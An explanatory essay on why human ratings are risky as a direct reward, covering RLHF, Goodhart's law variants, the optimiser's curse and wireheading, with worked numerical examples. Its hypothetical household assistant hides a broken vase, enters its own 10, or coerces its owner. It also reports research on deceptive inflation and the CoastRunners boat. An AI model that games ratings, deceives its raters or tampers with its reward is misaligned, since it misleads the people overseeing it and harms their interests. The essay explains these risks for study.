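# Goodhart's Law and Wireheading: Why Human Preferences Are Risky as a Direct Reward

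## What does it mean to use people's stated preferences as a reward?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to increase a number called the reward. The designer decides where the number comes from. A program that learns a video game can use the game's score, but there is no ready-made score for how helpful an answer was or how well a machine ran a house. An easy substitute is to ask people how pleased they are and use their answers as the reward. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with a version of this idea, and other developers have used it widely since.

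Two arguments count against using people's stated preferences as a reward, and both get stronger as the learner becomes more capable. The first rests on Goodhart's law: a measure that tracked a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises the measure. The second concerns wireheading, in which a learner gets high reward by interfering with the process that produces the reward, including the people who give it. To follow either argument, readers first need to know what a reward is and how a person's opinion becomes one.

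### How a reinforcement learner works

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat to introduce the parts of reinforcement learning. The *state* is the temperature of the room. The *actions* are turning the heater on or off. The *reward* is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. At the start, the policy is close to random and the temperature swings. After many rounds, the thermostat settles on heating the room when it is cold, because those choices brought more reward.

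What the learner maximises is the expected total reward over time:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here π is the policy, s and a are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, T is the number of steps, and 𝔼 is the average over all possible random outcomes. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Consider a household robot whose only reward is a rating from 0 to 10 that its owner enters on a kitchen tablet each evening. Its state is whatever its cameras and records show about the house, and its actions include cooking, cleaning, ordering supplies and talking to the owner. If it earns an 8 every evening with no end date, and γ is 0.9 per day, its total reward is 8 + 7.2 + 6.48 and so on, which comes to 80. If it instead spends one whole day practising recipes and leaves the house in a mess, it might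 earn a 0 that evening and a 10 every evening after, for a total of 90. A learner that maximises the total would choose the second plan. The great strength of the method is that the designer didn't have to think of that plan. But the learner would also choose any other plan that gives up one day's rating for a 10 every evening after, even if the owner would object to it.

The formula includes the reward but not what the owner wants. Standard treatments also assume that the reward is calculated in the learner's environment, where the learner cannot alter the calculation at will. This assumption simplifies the math, but it need not hold in a real kitchen, where the assistant can reach the tablet and could tamper with the reward.

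### The goal, the signal and the number

Three things are easy to confuse in discussions of this proposal. The *intended goal*, written V, is what people really want from the system. For the owner, that means a clean and safe house, decent food and an honest account of the day. No instrument can measure V directly. The *preference signal* is any expression of liking that enters training, such as a rating, a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers or the press of a button. The third is the number that the learning software actually receives. TheSignal and the number are both *proxies*, written U, which are measurable stand-ins for V.

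People can be sincere and still send a signal that misstates V. In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) gives the example of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food, water and daughter as a result. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) points out a less obvious source of error, which is that people mix their ends with their beliefs about how to reach them. An owner who believes that a smell of bleach means a hygienic kitchen will reward the smell, and the assistant will learn to produce it.

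A single number also loses information. Lambert notes that preferences change over people's lives, and that any model of them at best compresses many dimensions into one scale. A 7 might mean a fine dinner and a rude remark, or a dull dinner and good manners. He also warns about the word "value", which means an estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning and a principle in ethics. A claim that a system "has learned human values" can switch between these meanings without anyone noticing.

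The signal and the number are separate even in the tablet example, where only a few lines of code copy a 7 from the screen into memory. Training acts on the number, so if a child taps the screen or a bug turns 7 into 70, the learner adapts to the child's tap or the bug.

### Why the proposal attracts people

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) make the best case for rewarding approval in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda written largely at DeepMind. They observe that designers struggle to write reward functions partly because users understand their own goals only implicitly. Yet for many tasks, people can judge a result far more easily than they can produce it. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and both wrote presentable ones. Most readers will have a favourite, but hardly any could write down the rule behind their choice.

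Leike and colleagues support the point with an analogy from computer science. Finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, while checking a proposed trip is quick. If judging is that much easier than doing, people can train machines on tasks they could not perform themselves. Demonstrations don't offer this, because a learner that copies a person rarely becomes much better than that person. Judging outcomes also spares people from working out which of a thousand earlier steps led to a good result, because the learning algorithm does that.

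Defenders of this argument apply it to "many tasks", not all. Leike and colleagues give as exceptions machine code, which is too technical for most people to judge, and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, whose effects appear too late to inform a judgment. On such tasks, an unaided person's approval carries little information about V, so using it as a reward loses most of its appeal.

### Buttons, ratings and comparisons

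The simplest form of the proposal is a physical button that gives the AI reward when pressed. In *Reward button alignment*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes describes letting the AI experience a few presses, then promising more in return for useful work. In one of his examples, the AI is given $100,000 and told to turn it into $1 billion. The operator withdraws the billion, spends a year checking for lawbreaking and other "funny business", and only then presses the button. Byrnes expects this to get a lot of work out of the AI as long as it can't manipulate the operator or seize the button. But he calls it a terrible plan because he expects both conditions to fail as AI improves.

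Ratings carry more information than a button press. An early system called TAMER had people score an agent's actions and used the scores to learn what they would reward. People are poor at this because, according to Leike and colleagues, their scores tend to depend on how the learner is currently behaving, so the same act gets different scores at different times. An owner who gave 8 for a tidy kitchen in the first week may give 5 for it in the tenth. People also have limited attention, and a learner that needs weeks of play to master an Atari game makes too many moves for them to rate each one.

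Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) deals with both difficulties. People make comparisons, which come more easily than scores, and a second model learns to predict their choices and issues the rewards in their place. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that happens to share its title with Lambert's book, describe three stages for language models:

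1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good answers that people wrote, so that it responds to requests and does not merely continue a text.
2. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a *reward model* to the choices. In one pair from the survey, the question is who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a current source, and the rater preferred GPT-4's answer.
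3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

The second stage needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives answers y₁ and y₂ to prompt x the scores r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂), the probability that a person prefers y₁ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

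Equal scores give each answer a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. It does this by reducing a loss, which for each pair is −log σ(score of the chosen answer minus score of the rejected one). The loss is about 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points and about 2.13 when it trails by two.

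The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. A high score therefore means that people would probably pick this answer over the alternatives. It doesn't guarantee that the answer is good, because one answer in a pair wins even when both are false.

In the third stage the policy is the language model itself, the state is a prompt and the action is a complete answer. The objective is

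$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second is the *KL penalty*, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model, π_ref. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's new probability and its old one. An answer that is now ten times as probable as before contributes log 10, or about 2.3, each time it appears. With β at 0.1, that subtracts about 0.23 points from the reward. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to its starting point and the less it can change to raise its score.

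The standard recipe includes the penalty partly for ordinary engineering reasons, such as stable training. The penalty also protects against flaws in the reward. Without it, Liu and colleagues warn, the policy may drift far from the starting model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving.

The three forms differ mostly in what lies between the person and the learner.

| Form | Intended goal (V) | Preference signal | Number the learner receives |
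|---|---|---|---|
| Reward button | The job done lawfully and well | A press | A fixed reward per press |
| Evening rating | A well-run household | The owner's tap, 0 to 10 | The value the tablet stores |
| RLHF | True and useful answers | A choice between two answers | The reward model's score |

RLHF has the most steps between what is good and the reward, because its last step is a prediction of what a rater would say. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes a reward model as a target for optimisation, not an accurate picture of human values. Even a perfect prediction would leave a gap between what is good and what people evaluate as good. The data record approval, as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) stresses, and a model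 can exploit that gap.

Basic RLHF, however, gives the learner less to interfere with than a reward button does. Each round consists of one prompt and one answer, and the policy doesn't interact with a person while it trains. A household robot, or a software agent with access to the computers it runs on, has more opportunity to interfere.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also reward models for answers that a program can check, such as the result of a calculation, and other AI models supply many of the comparisons that people used to make. Even so, Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. The two objections apply most strongly when approval is the whole reward, and less strongly when the system treats a rating as evidence about the goal.

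### The broken vase and the self-awarded 10

The objection from Goodhart's law is that an owner's ratings match her wishes only for the kinds of behaviour she had in mind when she started rating. A learner that searches hard for high ratings will eventually find other behaviour that still gets high ratings but serves her goal poorly.

A rating is produced by a physical process involving an owner, a tablet and some software, and the assistant can act on all of them. The wireheading objection is that a capable enough assistant can raise its reward by taking over that process, whether or not anyone is pleased.

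Suppose the assistant knocks over a vase while dusting. If it reports the accident, it can expect a 4. Instead, it hides the pieces in the rubbish and moves a plant into the empty spot. The owner sees a tidy room and enters a 9. She gave the rating freely and the tablet recorded it correctly, but it is misleading because she judged only what she could see, and V includes things she couldn't. On another evening, the assistant doesn't clean the room at all. It opens the rating page and enters a 10 itself, so the rating doesn't reflect the owner's opinion, let alone her interests.

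Both acts are *reward hacking*, which *Steve Byrnes's Shortform* defines as getting high reward through strategies that whoever set up the reward did not want. Only the self-awarded 10 is wireheading. Leike and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between reward gaming, where the learner exploits a flaw in the reward, and reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. They separate the two because the remedies differ. Better judgement helps against gaming, because an owner who counts her vases or asks about them closes that loophole. Once the assistant types the number itself, careful judging no longer helps, and the owner needs a secure tablet, or more generally secure hardware, software and feedback.

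The distinction is less clear when the assistant acts on the owner herself. Hiding the pieces changes what she sees, but she still decides the rating. If the assistant threatens her, drugs her or wears her down until she enters 10 every night, it has taken control of part of the rating process. That is wireheading, even though she enters the number herself. Flattery falls somewhere between these cases.

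## Why does optimising a good measure make it a bad one?

An assistant that optimises hard for high ratings can help its owner less than it could have, or leave her worse off than if it had not optimised at all. People use Goodhart's law for both outcomes, but a smaller gain than expected doesn't show that a loss will follow. Harm requires further conditions, and the strength of the objection to using ratings as a reward depends on whether those conditions hold.

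### From monetary policy to machine learning

The British economist Charles Goodhart first stated the law in a 1975 paper on monetary policy in the United Kingdom. Governments that notice two economic quantities moving together often try to steer one by controlling the other. Goodhart wrote that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

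The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives two examples in *Goodhart's Curse*. If regulators require banks to hold reserves of 3%, accountants rearrange the balance sheet to fit the definition, and the figure becomes a much worse indicator of whether a bank is sound. IBM once paid its programmers per line of code, which weakened whatever link there had been between lines written and work done.

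The accountants and the programmers had their own motives, but a measure can fail even when no one is trying to cheat. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It describes four ways this can happen, which often occur together.

In the *regressional* variant, the proxy U is the goal V plus random noise. Choosing the option with the highest U therefore selects partly for high V and partly for noise that happened to raise U. If the owner's mood shifts her ratings up and down, the top-rated dinner of the year was probably good, but she was probably also in a good mood that evening.

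In the *extremal* variant, the relationship between U and V differs from one region to another. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, V = U + x up to some threshold and V = U + y above it. Suppose the owner gives higher ratings to richer food. Within the range of meals she normally eats, a little more butter improves dinner and does her no harm. If an assistant keeps adding butter, her meals leave that range, and her health suffers while the ratings stay high. Garrabrant's earlier post *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* gives a starker example. Let U be any whole number from 0 to 1,000, all equally likely, and let V equal U, except that V is 0 when U is 1,000. The correlation between U and V is about 0.99, but the option with the highest U has the lowest possible V.

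The *causal* variant arises when someone intervenes in the causal chain between goal and proxy. Once the assistant produces the smell of bleach without cleaning, the owner's rating no longer depends on whether the kitchen is clean. Manheim and Garrabrant also include setting the measure directly, as when a teacher alters students' grades. The assistant that enters its own rating of 10 does the same, so Goodhart's law and wireheading overlap here.

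The *adversarial* variant involves another party with different aims. In the model, the measure is the goal plus some other quantity X. The other party knows this and promotes options that combine a high X with its own interests. A grocer who wants the household's custom could put free chocolates in every delivery. Evenings with chocolates score higher, so the assistant keeps ordering from that grocer even if the vegetables are worse. Manheim and Garrabrant call it the "cobra effect" when whoever sets the measure also rewards others for raising it. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, British officials paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. Like the breeders, a learner that gets its reward from ratings has an incentive to raise the measure even when that doesn't serve the goal, whether or not it has any other aim.

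### The best of 1,000 dinners

The regressional case is the mildest, and simple arithmetic gives the size of the effect. Suppose an assistant can choose among 1,000 dinner plans. Each plan's true value V is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its rating is U = V + error, where the error is drawn independently from the same distribution.

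Variances add, so U has variance 2 and a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the top-rated plan scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6 on U. V and the error have equal variance, so each accounts on average for half of that score, and the plan's true value is about 2.3. An assistant that could read V directly would have found a plan worth about 3.2.

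The owner gets less than the ideal plan would give her, but far more than an average plan, which is worth 0. Choosing the plan with the highest U is the best anyone can do without more information. If the assistant searches a million plans, the one it chooses scores about 6.9 on U and 3.4 on V, so the extra search still helps her.

The rating has nevertheless become a poor measure. The correlation between U and V is 0.71 across all plans, but only about 0.25 among the top thousandth by rating, because plans with similar ratings differ mostly in luck. In this example, the rating largely stops distinguishing good plans from bad ones at the top, as Goodhart's law predicts, even though V never falls.

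### Why an unbiased estimate misleads a search

Yudkowsky coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of Goodhart's law and the *optimiser's curse*, a result from decision analysis. Estimates are unbiased if their errors average out to zero across all the times they are made. But even when estimates are unbiased, the highest one is usually too high, so someone who picks the option with the highest estimate usually overestimates its value. Similarly, the winner of an auction is likely to be someone who overestimated what the item was worth.

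His example has ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of $2. The other five would each lose $20, and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of $100. None of the estimates is biased, but the highest estimate among the five losing actions averages about $96, compared with about $12 among the five good ones. Someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a losing one about nine times in ten.

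A standard remedy is to distrust surprising estimates in proportion to their noise. The ten true values average −$5, with a standard deviation of $15. A chooser who knows this, and knows how noisy each estimate is, would cut the $96 estimate to about −$3, leave the $12 one almost unchanged, and so take a good action. Yudkowsky replies that the correction relies on the chooser's figures for the averages and the noise. If those figures are badly wrong for any actions, a wide enough search will tend to find those actions. The owner of a household robot is poorly placed to make this correction, since nobody has told her which 10s to distrust.

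The curse gets worse as the learner becomes more capable, because it considers more options and so comes across larger errors. This can happen without any hostility to the owner, as long as options with very high U are unusually likely to be ones where U overstates V. Yudkowsky concedes that no one has convincingly stated exactly when the curse applies. He gives the normal distribution as a case where taking the highest U remains the best strategy.

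### Heavy tails

Whether more search keeps helping depends on how often very large errors occur. With normal errors, a rating of 10 most likely comes from a V of about 5 and an error of about 5, because a single draw of 10 is much rarer than two draws of 5. Some distributions behave differently. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, which means that

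$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(\text{error} > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t>0.$$

For example, suppose that V is standard normal and that the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x above 1. One error in 100 is then larger than 10, while the chance that V exceeds 10 is less than one in 10²². Almost every plan with a very high rating therefore gets that rating because of a huge error. The table compares the two kinds of error for the same V.

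| Plans searched | Best V available | Normal error: winner's U | Normal error: winner's V | Heavy-tailed error: winner's typical U | Heavy-tailed error: winner's average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 | about 40 | about 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 3.4 | about 1,200 | below 0.01 |

With the heavy-tailed error, searching a thousand times as many plans makes the result worse, leaving it barely better than a plan picked at random. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. It assumes that V and the error are independent, and considers the average V of all options whose U exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, this average grows without limit if the error's tail is light enough and V has no upper limit. If the error's tail is heavy enough compared with V's, it falls back to the average for all options. Despite its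 name, catastrophic Goodhart in this sense leaves people no worse off than if no one had optimised.

Optimising a measure can also harm the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law *weak* when further optimisation is useless for the goal and *strong* when it damages the goal. Assuming that the gap between measure and goal is independent of the goal, they prove that the tail of the gap's distribution determines which form occurs. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They find that dependence doesn't change the kind of effect when goal and gap both have light tails. They also construct an example with a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed gap in which overoptimisation occurs.

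Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for chatbot-written text were close to normally distributed, though its scores for random strings were harder to classify. A search for extreme scores reached only 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. These results are mildly reassuring about those two models, which are small by today's standards. However, Kwa and colleagues doubt that a reward model's errors are independent of quality in practice, and their guarantee of good results requires that independence.

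### One bad answer among three

A dependent error can do harm even when it is small and strictly limited. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example in which a language model has three possible answers to a prompt, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The model initially gives each of the first two answers 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time.

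The reward is 60% quality and 40% a feature that raters happened to like, such as a confident tone. The bad answer has the maximum amount of that feature, so the rewards come to 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. On the model's ordinary output, the correlation between reward and quality is about 0.88, so a developer who checked the reward on a sample of normal answers would have little reason to worry.

At the optimum of training with a KL penalty, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), where β is the weight on the penalty. A lower β therefore means harder optimisation.

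| β | Good answer | Middling answer | Bad answer | Mean reward | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77.1% | 19.0% | 3.8% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 91.7% | 1.7% | 6.6% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.00625 | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.630 | 0.650 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Quality first rises and then falls because the gaps between the rewards differ in size. The good answer's reward is 0.14 higher than the middling one's, so even weak optimisation moves probability from the middling answer to the good one. The bad answer's reward is only 0.02 higher than the good one's, which has little effect until β is very small. Mean quality peaks at about 0.86, when β is between 0.03 and 0.04, and is lower than before training once β falls below about 0.008. Mean reward keeps rising as β falls, so a developer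 who watched only the reward would see steady progress. Experiments with real reward models have produced curves of the same shape.

A slightly better reward would have changed the outcome. If quality made up 62% of the reward instead of 60%, the good answer would outscore the bad one by 0.634 to 0.628, and the hardest possible optimisation would bring mean quality to 0.9. Under extreme optimisation, only the top-ranked option matters. A high average correlation is very weak evidence of which option that will be, especially when that option is rare in the data.

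### Less gain or real harm?

In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong points out that maximising a measure U can't, by definition, raise the goal V by more than maximising V itself would, but that this doesn't mean V will eventually fall. For any V that falls as U climbs, there is another possible goal, V′ = 2U − V, that is exactly as close to U in ordinary conditions but rises faster than U when V falls.

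In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong describes a nail factory where the true goal is the number of nails and the proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal. A powerful machine that maximises the proxy will eventually fill the world with useless rods. That would be an excellent result for someone whose goal was twice the number of straight pieces minus the number of nails. Armstrong argues that people who expect harm, rather than a gain like this, must be relying on something they know about human values. Maximising a proxy can also have good results in more natural cases. If the goal is average welfare and the proxy is the welfare of the worst-off person, raising the proxy very high must also raise the goal.

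Several readers objected that V′ is a trick because it has U built into it. One of them suggested a better default: a correlation between U and V in ordinary conditions is not enough reason to expect one in extreme conditions, though there may be another reason to expect it. For example, an object's mass stays correlated with its number of protons and neutrons over an enormous range because the two are physically linked.

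An owner's rating responds to only part of what she cares about. She lowers it when she sees a dirty floor, but a slow leak behind a wall or the balance of a savings account she never checks doesn't affect it.

### Do resources have to be limited?

A leak that nobody rates might stay as it is while the ratings go up. But competition for resources is a reason to expect the search to make neglected things worse. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a world with several attributes that a person values. More of any attribute is better, but they all draw on limited resources, and each has a minimum below which it can't go. The proxy covers only some of the attributes.

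They prove that if a machine reaches a maximum of such a proxy, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes, and so raise the proxy further.

Their illustration is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the community's well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. Their squares may add up to at most 100. The proxy contains only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total value of 16. As the system shifts resources evenly towards revenue and engagement, total value climbs to 20, when all four stand at 5, then falls to about 14.1,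 when revenue and engagement reach 7.07 and the other two reach 0. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

Limited resources lead to harm only if the neglected attribute matters enough, though, as a reader of *All I know is Goodhart* showed with a simpler case. Let V = x + 2y, let the proxy be x alone, and let x and y total at most 20. Starting from x = 2 and y = 10, V is 22. It rises to 30 while there are resources to spare, then falls to 20 as the machine gives up all of y to get more x. If x were worth twice as much as y, V would rise the whole way.

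Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a stronger theorem, in which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually makes things arbitrarily bad if two conditions hold. First, some omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Second, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or arbitrarily bad. Diminishing returns are one way to meet the second condition, because each further gain in revenue is eventually worth less than the diversity lost to achieve it.

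The philosopher Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this theorem misses many ordinary failures. It excludes any goal with a limit to how bad things can get, though a proxy can clearly do damage in those cases too. It also doesn't establish that harm will occur in a particular case, because the omitted attribute may reach its minimum early. In his example, value is happiness x plus beauty y, neither can go below 0, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A machine that maximises happiness alone ends at a value of about 4.25. That is a loss of 1.75 if x and y both start at 3, but a small gain if both start at 2, though still well below the best possible value of about 6.64.

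Neth replaces the theorem's condition with two others that match the two outcomes:

- *Minimal Balance* holds if, wherever V is as high as it can be, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then falls short of the best possible result.
- *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every possible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than they are now.

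Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the argument is only as good as the case for Actual Balance in a given setting. That case is easy to make for a household, because no number of delicious dinners would make up for an assistant that ignored the risks of food poisoning and fire. But Neth's result applies in the long run, to a machine that reaches the maximum, and it gives no estimate of how soon the damage begins.

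The harm requires only options that score high on U and low on V, a search strong enough to find them, and something of value that they displace. It can occur even without the *fragility* that some people use to explain it, meaning that the loss of one component of human values would destroy most of the total. The recommender's value is a plain sum and still ends below where it started. Fragility makes the harm larger. If value were the product of the four attributes, it would climb from 49 to 625 and then fall to zero. The harm can also occur without a budget of money or materials. Gans's three answers have no such budget, but the model can give only one answer at a time, so each bad answer replaces a better one.

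### Finding the turning point

If quality rises before it falls, developers could in principle stop at the peak. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that no one can locate the peak in advance, because people can't write V down as a formula and so can't measure the tail of the gap between U and V. They add that the gap can grow in any of the many respects that a proxy leaves open. They conclude that harmful overoptimisation is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, and call for a limit on how far developers optimise such systems.

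The claim that the turning point is unknown is better supported than the claim about the default. The theorems behind the second claim cover particular families of distributions, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. But light tails would not rule out harm, which occurs in Gans's example even though all the rewards lie between 0.48 and 0.64.

Even a small error can lead to an early turning point or a large loss, particularly if the learner can collect the same reward repeatedly. Marklund and colleagues analyse a proxy that matches the true reward except that it also gives a twentieth of the goal's reward for reaching an earlier stage. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, but the learner must then wait about 1,000 steps before trying again. Pursuing the goal yields about 0.1 per step, while staying at the earlier stage yields 5 per step, so a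 learner that maximises the proxy stays there and never reaches the goal.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing agent that did something similar. In the video game CoastRunners, players try to finish a race quickly, but they score points by hitting targets along the route. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players. The score was a good guide to racing only when the game was played the way people normally play it, even though the score had no noise and no one had tampered with it.

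The researchers listed human feedback among the remedies they were exploring, and thought a very small amount might have kept the agent from going in circles. That seems right, since anyone watching would give a low rating to a burning boat that never finishes. But the viewer's rating is also a proxy, and a learner trained on it would start searching for whatever the viewer fails to notice or wrongly approves of.

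## How do people's ratings differ from what they want?

Averaging an owner's ratings of her household assistant reduces random error but doesn't remove a consistent bias. Suppose her mood typically shifts a rating by 2 points up or down. Over 100 similar evenings, the resulting error in the average shrinks to about 0.2 points. But if she also adds a point whenever the kitchen smells of bleach, that point is still there after 100 evenings. After 10,000, the learner has a more precise estimate of the extra point and can exploit it more reliably.

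Random mistakes in people's ratings can be harmless. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from an earlier result about raters who see everything that happened and choose between outcomes with Bradley–Terry probabilities. These raters often pick the worse outcome, but with enough comparisons, a developer can learn how often each outcome wins and invert the Bradley–Terry formula to recover every score, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. This result doesn't hold when raters make systematic mistakes or see only part of what happened.

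### What the owner cannot see

Lang and colleagues keep the other assumptions and drop only the one about seeing everything. Their rater sees an observation o(s) of the true events s, forms a belief B about what may have happened, and judges by the average value under that belief. If G is the true value of a sequence of events, its apparent value is

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\mid o(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

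Standard RLHF treats the rater's choices as judgments of the events themselves, so it learns the apparent value and trains the policy to maximise it.

Suppose, in the hidden vase example, that an evening with nothing broken is worth 10 to the owner. A breakage that the assistant reports lowers this to 4, and a hidden one lowers it to 2 because she also loses the chance to have the vase repaired. When she sees a tidy room and hears nothing, she thinks there is a one-in-eight chance of a hidden breakage, so she rates the evening ⅞ × 10 + ⅛ × 2 = 9. The assistant can also spend part of the evening showing her every shelf. This proves that nothing is broken but delays dinner, so the evening is worth 9.5.

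| What happened | What the assistant does | True value | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing broke | Works quietly | 10 | 9 |
| Nothing broke | Shows her every shelf | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| The vase broke | Reports it | 4 | 4 |
| The vase broke | Hides the pieces | 2 | 9 |

A learner that maximises ratings gives the tour on evenings when nothing breaks and hides the pieces when something does. If something breaks one evening in ten, its ratings average 9.45 and the true value averages 8.75. An assistant that worked quietly and reported breakages would average only 8.5 in ratings but 9.4 in true value.

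Lang and colleagues call the hiding *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the learner looks better than the best policy and the rater overestimates the learner more. They call the tour *overjustification*, meaning that the rater underestimates the learner less than they underestimate the best policy, but the learner has given up true value to achieve this. They prove that at least one of the two must occur if the policy that looks best is not truly best, the truly best policy does not look best, and the same events always look the same to the rater. This is because apparent value equals true value plus overestimation minus underestimation, so a policy that gains apparent value without gaining true value must increase overestimation or reduce underestimation.

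The owner can't fix this by becoming more suspicious. If she puts the chance of a hidden breakage at p, she rates a quiet, tidy evening 10 − 8p. Hiding a breakage raises the learner's rating whenever p is below 75%, and giving the tour raises it whenever p is above 6.25%, so every level of suspicion encourages at least one of them. Lang and colleagues identify an exception, which they consider unrealistic. A rater who knew the learner's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its effects would judge it correctly on average.

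*When Your AIs Deceive You* gives examples in which an assistant installs software while the user sees only a log. The assistant can suppress error messages, or fill the log with detail the user would rather not read. In small simulations, the learner switched between behaviours almost exactly where the theory predicted. Lang's blog post on the paper gives a household example of overjustification, in which a child told to vacuum the house follows the parents around and cleans whichever room they are in. The parents see plenty of vacuuming, but the house gets no cleaner and they have to put up with the noise wherever they go. The post adds that an AI can deceive people in this sense without intending to, if training favours behaviour that leaves them with false beliefs.

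### Rating now what matters later

The owner enters her rating after dinner, but food poisoning may not appear until the next day, so she has to guess how things will turn out. People often misjudge even their own enjoyment. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a 2023 dialogue with fellow AI safety researcher Eli Tyre, John Wentworth describes a day at a theme park where queues took up 95% of the time but make up only about 30% of the memory. An assistant that planned outings to get high ratings the next morning could ignore the queues. Wentworth also recalls research in which the length of people's commutes affected their happiness far more than they expected.

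Accurate forecasts cause a different problem. A person choosing between two cars considers how well each will age, so the choice reflects expected future benefits as well as present ones. Marklund and colleagues show what can happen when a learner treats all these benefits as immediate.

Their example, in which a small reward for an earlier stage kept a learner from ever reaching its goal, has three states. In the *common state*, where the reward is 0, a learner that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability at each step. It then reaches the *instrumental goal*, a means to an end, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move to the *terminal goal*, the end that people want, which gives a large reward and returns the learner to the common state.

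In one example, Marklund and colleagues set the large reward at 20 and the probability at 1 in 15. A learner that always moves on spends 15 of every 17 steps in the common state and one in each of the other two, so it averages (20 − 1)/17, or about 1.12 per step. A learner that stays at the instrumental goal averages −1 per step, the worst possible result.

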